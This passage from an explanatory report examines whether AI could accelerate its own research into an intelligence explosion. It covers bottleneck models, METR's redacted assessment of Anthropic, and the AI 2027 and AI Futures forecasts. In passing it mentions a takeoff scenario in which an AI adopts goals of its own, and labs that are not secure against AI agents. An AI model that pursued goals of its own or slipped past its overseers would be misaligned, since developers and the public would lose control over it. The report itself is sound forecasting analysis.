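A shortage of compute could also make algorithmic ideas less useful. Ho's review drew on an early version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which traced most past efficiency gains to two changes that help more in larger training runs. The revised version roughly halves the estimated total gain between 2012 and 2023, to 3,360-fold, but reaches the same conclusion. At the scale of 2023, replacing the LSTM, an older design, with an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and training data multiplied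 that by 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

The same improvements helped much less in small training runs. With 10^15 calculations, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested made training 7.9 times as efficient when combined. Including better data and other improvements that they took from the literature brings the total to about 76-fold. Combining separate studies of each change would also have exaggerated progress, because multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold, almost three times what the changes achieved together.

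Researchers can therefore measure rapid progress even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose developers train the same modern transformer with more compute every year. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the 63% annual gain would disappear too.

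In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve *r*. The estimate of 1.2 used in Forethought's simulation would fall to 0.6, and even the estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to 0.95. He accepts that this could very plausibly block a software explosion.

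Still, even if the supply of chips stopped growing, it would already be large. A new design as superior as the transformer would immediately show its full advantage at today's scale, though that advantage would then stop growing. The transformer's advantage may also be smaller than Gundlach and colleagues found, since better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

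### Running out of human examples

To train efficiently, developers enlarge the model and its data in roughly equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the text has to double every year and grow a thousandfold in a decade. The amount of text people write grows much more slowly. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's analysis says most researchers think returns from training on public text began to diminish severely years ago.

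However, a software explosion may not need more text. Better software needs less data to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Forethought therefore thinks the quality of the data and the range of skills it covers are more likely to be obstacles than the amount.

AI companies now improve their training data largely by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best experts, people can no longer provide examples that are better than its own work.

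AI would then have to make its own training data. One method is to let a model think for a long time about a problem and train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Another is to set problems that are much easier to check than to solve, as in mathematics and programming.

Research judgement is harder to train this way. Ord warns that performance on tasks without checkable answers may level off even with unlimited effective compute. An AI could therefore keep improving at the parts of research with checkable answers while its judgement fell behind.

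New ideas create a further problem, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs involving it. If AI invented a replacement, no such training data would exist at first. People can learn a new method from a few papers, but current models need many more examples. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it invented, until it generated enough examples or could learn from fewer.

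Davidson expects these problems to slow an explosion without stopping the acceleration, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. He argues that they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 10, 9 and 8.1 months, and each takes 50% longer, they will take 15, 13.5 and 12.2 months, so each step is still shorter than the last.

That works only if the added difficulty stays in proportion. If good data became a further 20% harder to make at each step, each step would take 8% longer than the one before (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), and progress would slow. Nobody has measured how quickly better-than-human data gets harder to make, since AI has produced it mainly in games, mathematics and other areas with clear answers. The reader of Epoch AI adds that by the time AI automates research, companies will probably have spent tens of billions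 of dollars on practice tasks for every kind of office work, so the easy gains may be gone.

Outside AI research, data can be slow to collect. Forethought argues that a good learning method transfers well even when a trained model does not. For example, a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning method can master both games. An AI that learned as efficiently as people would need only as much experience as they do, and a thousand people in one occupation could provide about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. Forethought expects businesses to resist sharing this data at first, but guesses that AI would still learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

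Recording more people makes the data more varied but does not shorten the wait for results. Four months of video from a thousand doctors can't show which treatments cause harm after five years. The delay matters most in fields such as drug development and education, but even AI researchers may not know how good a new design is until they finish a full training run.

### Why a singularity needs vanishing delays

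Equations like Jones's assume that an improvement starts to help with research the moment it exists. Ord examined what happens without that assumption, after first showing that even instant feedback can accelerate forever without becoming infinite. His example is:

Ȧ = *A* log *A*

Here log is the natural logarithm. Dividing both sides by *A* gives Ȧ/*A* = log *A*. The left side is the growth rate of *A*, which is also the speed at which log *A* rises. So log *A* grows in proportion to itself, or exponentially, and the solution is:

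*A*(*t*) = *A*₀^(*e*^*t*)

This means *A* is squared at regular intervals. If it starts at 10, it becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10^16. Its percentage growth rate doubles each time, so growth is superexponential, but *A* is finite at every date.

The general test is to add up the time needed for each small increase in *A*. If Ȧ = *f*(*A*), the time to reach infinity is:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

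For *f*(*A*) = *A*², the total is 1/*A*₀, so *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. For *A* log *A*, the total has no limit, so *A* stays finite at every date. Ord suggests that *A* log *A* growth might arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log *A*, because they learn a little from one another. He admits that this is a narrow case, since duplicated work or harder ideas could easily slow growth further.

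It becomes the usual case once each round of improvement takes time. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of round *n*, and Δ*A*ₙ the amount that the round adds to *A*. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite.
- Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … grows to infinity.

In the proof, each round adds a finite amount to *A*, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many rounds. These fit into a finite period only if their lengths have a finite sum. The total gain must also have no upper limit, or *A* would settle at some fixed level. If both conditions hold, *A* passes every finite level within that period.

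A fixed cycle therefore rules out a singularity, however large the gains. The table compares four cases in which every round doubles *A* and the first takes three months:

| Length of each round | Rounds completed in the first year | Growth of *A* in that year | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | 4 | 16-fold | No |
| 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on | 30 | About 1 billion-fold | No |
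| Halves each time, but never falls below a week | 31 | About 2 billion-fold | No |
| Halves each time without limit | Infinitely many | Infinite after 6 months | Yes |

If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Even gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would then produce a singularity, because their sum has no limit. Rounds of fixed length would not produce one, even if each multiplied *A* by a million. Solomonoff's computers reach infinity because each generation halves the wait for the next.

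Ord thinks there is almost certainly a minimum time that each round of improvement takes. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but a better training method takes months to use, and a new way of making chips can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones also advance. Growth would therefore accelerate while AI shortened these times, become fast exponential growth once they reached the minimum, and eventually level off.

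Early data could not show whether a singularity lay ahead. If *A* grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and so on up to 120% in the twelfth, it would rise about 300-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Ord therefore suggests that companies may need to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

### Can developers avoid the wait for training?

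The most important delay today is the training run, which takes about three months for a leading model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) examines how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. Davidson estimates that, without the delay, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, developers would also have to halve the training time, which they could do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Progress would still accelerate, but about 20% more slowly.

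The cost is larger if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their runs. Forethought modelled this with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to training. The table shows how long capabilities take to become infinite in the model:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
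|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if training still takes about 100 days when the explosion begins. The infinities depend on training times shrinking towards zero, which Ord doubts, so the table is a better guide to the size of the delay than to the final outcome. Shorter runs also require developers to keep spreading the work efficiently over many chips. If they couldn't, retraining would slow progress much more.

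Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, through post-training, better tools and more efficient code. Epoch AI lists estimates that one such method often improves a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The first models trained to reason before answering gained about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. A company could therefore make several large improvements in the three months it waits for its next model.

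How far this can go is unclear. Gains of that size came from a few methods found over several years, and may not multiply when combined, as Gundlach and colleagues found for changes to pre-training. If the underlying model sets a limit, as Ord expects, developers would make bursts of progress between training runs but would still have to wait for those runs.

None of these limits would make automated research slow. Ord points out that running today's progress at ten times its speed, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of advances every year. If training still took three months, a company could produce four models a year, each about two and a half years ahead of the one before. A tenfold speed-up is well below Davidson's ceiling of about 30, but above the ceiling of less than 8 that follows from giving compute a two-thirds weight. Whether AI could bring years of progress in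 months therefore depends much more on the supply of compute than on whether growth could ever become infinite.

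## What measurements inside AI companies show

Most estimates of the feedback loop come from outside the companies that build leading models, but in the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed some internal evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, staff of METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending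 on AI agents.

Most of the staff on METR's project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns should slow research unless its inputs grow remarkably fast.

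The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that the scores of the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but those of the unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

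Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks also change the estimate, from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

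METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, reports that Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggested that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals or used an unusually large amount of training compute. METR's access helps most with the compute explanation, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

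Together, these estimates imply that AI had not quite doubled the pace by itself. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without that contribution would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Software progress must have sped up more than overall progress, however. Suppose that software and compute each provided half of the earlier progress, as Forethought assumes, and that compute kept growing at its old rate. Software then has to improve three times as fast to double the total:

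½ + ½ × 3 = 2

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes mainly as an assistant, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. METR saw no shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived. A threefold speed-up in software is too small to test the argument about chips, because even the pessimistic estimates put the ceiling at about sixfold.

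### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data it had seen. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show METR at all. The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

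Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to measure. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He also acknowledged a commercial motive and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

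*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) objects that the public received a conclusion without the evidence. Its example is a document from August, in which Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Readers of the public version could not have known that the private version put the best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

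The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress through AI-assisted research as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

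Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, which is some reason to trust it. However, METR depends on those companies for access and accepts free use of their models. The redactions weaken some findings more than others. Outsiders can examine the published AECI trend, but they have little evidence to check AI's 80% share or the absence of bottlenecks.

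The 80% figure is the more doubtful of the two. Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also hire more people, run more experiments or buy more data.

### Time horizons and the ECI in November 2026

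Tests of public models provide a partial check on Anthropic's figures. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, reports that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

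A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling that METR found for 2019 to 2025, but it isn't clear that the pace has risen further during 2026. In January, METR had already estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its original tasks and 89 days on a larger set. Changing the tasks altered the estimate by almost a fifth.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows slightly stronger signs of acceleration. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, so the record has risen 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year, which is faster than the trend but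 well short of double it.

The two measures agree fairly well. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. The time horizon would then double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and about every three months at 19 points a year. METR's figure of 3.6 months is between the two.

A new training method can speed up AI progress without a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer.

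### Task lengths in real research

In September, OpenAI published its models' monthly success rates on tasks of different lengths in actual research, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of a fast takeoff, predicted task lengths more than 100 times too long. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than these forecasts implied.

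Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the work well might finish up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as ten hours in METR's tests could count as one hour inside a company. This could account for much of the gap, but not for all of a 33-fold or 41-fold difference.

The comparison also depends on which success rate is used. If success falls with task length along a logistic curve, as METR assumes, OpenAI's 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks and the 80% rate at 16 minutes imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times as long, so familiarity with the work could explain most of the gap at the 50% level.

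If the same curve kept its shape, the rise from 23% in March to 46% in October means that task lengths doubled a little more than twice in seven months, or about once every three months. This is a rough calculation from a few published points, and the mix of tasks may have changed. The result is still compatible with Naam's finding if models have become better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. People would then still have to catch the failures, which would limit how far they could withdraw from the work.

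### Why the measures disagree

Companies and their staff report very different gains depending on what they measure:

| Measure | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported productivity at Anthropic | About 12-fold | Working without AI |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | 8-fold | 2024 |
| Pace of Anthropic's benchmark progress | About 2-fold | March 2024 to October 2025 |
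| Experiments per OpenAI researcher | 1.6-fold | Before a 124-fold rise in token use |

Code volume is the weakest evidence about takeoff. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent company, says AI generates half of Google's new code. These shares show how widely staff use AI, but a company can produce far more code without producing better models any sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Code volume also doesn't measure quality. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed one coding benchmark's automatic tests.

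Even so, eight times as much code may imply a substantial gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, AI has more than doubled the output of individual researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a simple case, output grows with the square root of the amount of code if the rest of a researcher's work stays the same, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If coding matters much less, with an exponent of 0.1, output rises only 8^0.1, or about 1.2, times. One reader objected that AI lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often, in which case much of the extra code adds little.

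The self-reported gain is the largest and the least reliable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff and is double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

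People may also confuse speed with value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, not how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. A researcher might use AI to build in minutes an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, but the dashboard may be worth little, and the researcher would never have built it without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to be true, Anthropic would have to be just as well off without AI if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

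But even a very large gain for individuals could mean only a modest one for the company. If labour makes up a third of research inputs, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and compute for experiments stays fixed, a true 12-fold gain in labour multiplies research effort by only 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. OpenAI's small rise in experiments per researcher is consistent with this.

The pace of benchmark progress comes closest to what models of takeoff predict, because it measures how quickly AI improves. But a pace that doubles once and then stays constant is not an explosion. METR thinks AI's contribution is growing, but a year of data is too little to show whether that growth will continue. The doubling also can't be compared directly with the 15% gain in research productivity per ECI point that Cunningham and colleagues calculate, because the doubling partly reflects growth in other inputs.

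The most direct test is to measure what AI adds to a real research problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

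People spend very roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement in the speedrun, mostly on ideas that fail. METR estimated that even the best of the six models was cheaper than people only for budgets up to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. The latest models may do considerably better. If they remained cheaper than people at much larger budgets, that would be stronger evidence of automated research than any increase in the amount of code.

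## What scenario models and expert surveys forecast

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, changed several prominent forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that models takeoff, now expects AI to make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027. In December 2025, its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had expected this to happen in 2031.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

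A takeoff forecast needs a starting date and a speed. Early forecasters estimated the starting date by comparing computers with the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and later revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, and from that forecast 2050. Davidson's compute-centric model originally gave 2040, but with newer figures for compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

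A cruder method is to extrapolate the revenue of AI companies. In late 2025 the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about fourfold annually. Six more years at that rate would bring it to around $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy. Every earlier technology industry stopped growing this fast long before it reached that size, so few people rely on this method alone.

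Forecasts of takeoff speed are less well supported than forecasts of dates. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted his group's model less on speed than on dates, and that he expected little new evidence on speed within a year.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that ends in superintelligence. The story forks near the end, and appendices give numerical forecasts. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 could later pass for a slightly garbled history of them. *AI 2027* describes one possible path so specifically that most of its details are bound to be wrong. Lifland recalls in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he gave only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI adopts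 in the story.

The story follows a fictional American company through four milestones. The definitions below are the ones the group now uses.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the work of a company's programmers if all were as good as the best, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all AI research, so human researchers are obsolete | August 2027 |
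| Superintelligent AI researcher | Leads the best human researcher by twice as much as the best leads the median one | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Has a similar lead over the best people at virtually every cognitive task | December 2027 |

The authors estimated each step by first guessing how long the existing human researchers would need for it without AI. They then guessed how much AI would speed up research at each milestone, and simulated the step with the speed-up rising along the way. A step that would take people four years would take less than five months if research ran ten times as fast.

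In the resulting model, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 70% as long as the last. If the first doubling took three months, infinitely many doublings would fit into ten months. The 70% figure determines how explosive the takeoff is, but its basis was weak, because the authors derived it from their own guess about how long people would need for the first step.

### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced these estimates in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research in three stages.

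**Automating coding.** The first stage ends with the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using it for coding. The model extends METR's time horizon trend until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs. The trend can slow if chips, money and staff grow more slowly, or speed up as AI helps with research. Each doubling may also be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

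**Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once coding takes little effort, the project runs short of compute for experiments, so it gains most from choosing experiments better. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher.

In the model's explosion stage, AI does all the research, and better research taste alone can keep the acceleration going if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, taste does not improve fast enough, and each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. Doubling times shrink in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

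If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about eight months with the old ratio of 0.7 and 22 months with the new median of 1.2. Growth in compute shortens these times somewhat. Superintelligence follows the automated coder within one year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. In some of the other simulations, the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more chips. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and its effects on the wider economy.

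### One parameter and 21 years

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticizes the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters, one of which can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before.

Nobody can yet measure well whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in the same 40 months. But the first three doublings take 12 months at the steady rate and almost 11 at the accelerating one, a difference that a change in METR's set of tasks could easily hide. When Kokotajlo assumed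 steady exponential growth, his date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he used the faster trend of recent years.

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so AI that does half the tasks doubles the effect of each researcher, and AI that does 99% multiplies it by 100. As effective compute grows, *f* follows an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100%, which is a deliberately cautious assumption.

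In Thomas Kwa's model, the median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI R&D in 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

But Kwa's inputs are also very uncertain. His range for how quickly capability turns into automation implies that going from automating half of the tasks to 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. At his starting rates of fivefold yearly growth in software efficiency and 2.6-fold growth in compute, that would take from under three years to seven and a half. He took such ranges from other forecasting models and from asking around, so his result does not independently confirm theirs. His model also ends before takeoff, because it has no separate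 role for superhuman research taste.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland each enter their own estimates into the model and then adjust the result using their own judgement. The table shows their medians, the dates by which each gave a milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
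| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last two rows are for a harder milestone, so the forecasts moved forward by more than the dates alone suggest.

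The forecasts made in December 2025 gave later dates mostly because of corrections to the model. With Lifland's inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, about five years later. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-ups. Including compute for experiments added about a year, slower expected growth in compute and staff added another, and revised estimates of other inputs accounted for the rest.

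*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates because coding agents had improved faster than AI Futures Project expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also decided that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

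By August the group had started to put most weight on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accepted that disagreements about the time horizon trend could lead to vastly different dates. Kokotajlo thought AI made coding twice as fast as normal and that an automated coder would make it 20 times as fast. He also thought the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

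The largest single change followed METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
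|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

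The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them depend on figures from Anthropic. The February date also comes from the few surviving simulations of a model that had just failed a test, and its authors have not worked out why it failed. At the low end of METR's range, AI's own effect would be only about 1.2-fold. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure for May, so if the low end is right, AI's contribution hardly grew in six months.

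Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, found only a small acceleration on a similar measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

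### How AI 2027 has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have graded it several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at 70% to 90%. These figures are averages, and the pace varied widely between areas.

AI capabilities mostly lagged behind the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. METR's measured time horizons kept up with the scenario's underlying model, but grew at only two thirds of the pace of its published curve, which contained an error. Naam found that in real research at OpenAI and Google, AI handles far shorter tasks than the scenario predicted.

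The prediction that matters most for takeoff, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored very badly at first. In comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that this was mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, so their whole curve started too high. If METR's November estimate is right, AI's effect on research is now five months ahead of their scenario.

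Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year in 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic earned around $65 billion a year, while the scenario's leading company earned $38 billion. Company valuations were lower than predicted in 2025 but had roughly caught up by the middle of 2026.

On **security**, companies did worse than the story assumed. In August 2026, the authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was as secure as the story's leading company, which by then could keep out organised cybercriminals and disloyal staff. Their reason was that neither was secure against current AI agents.

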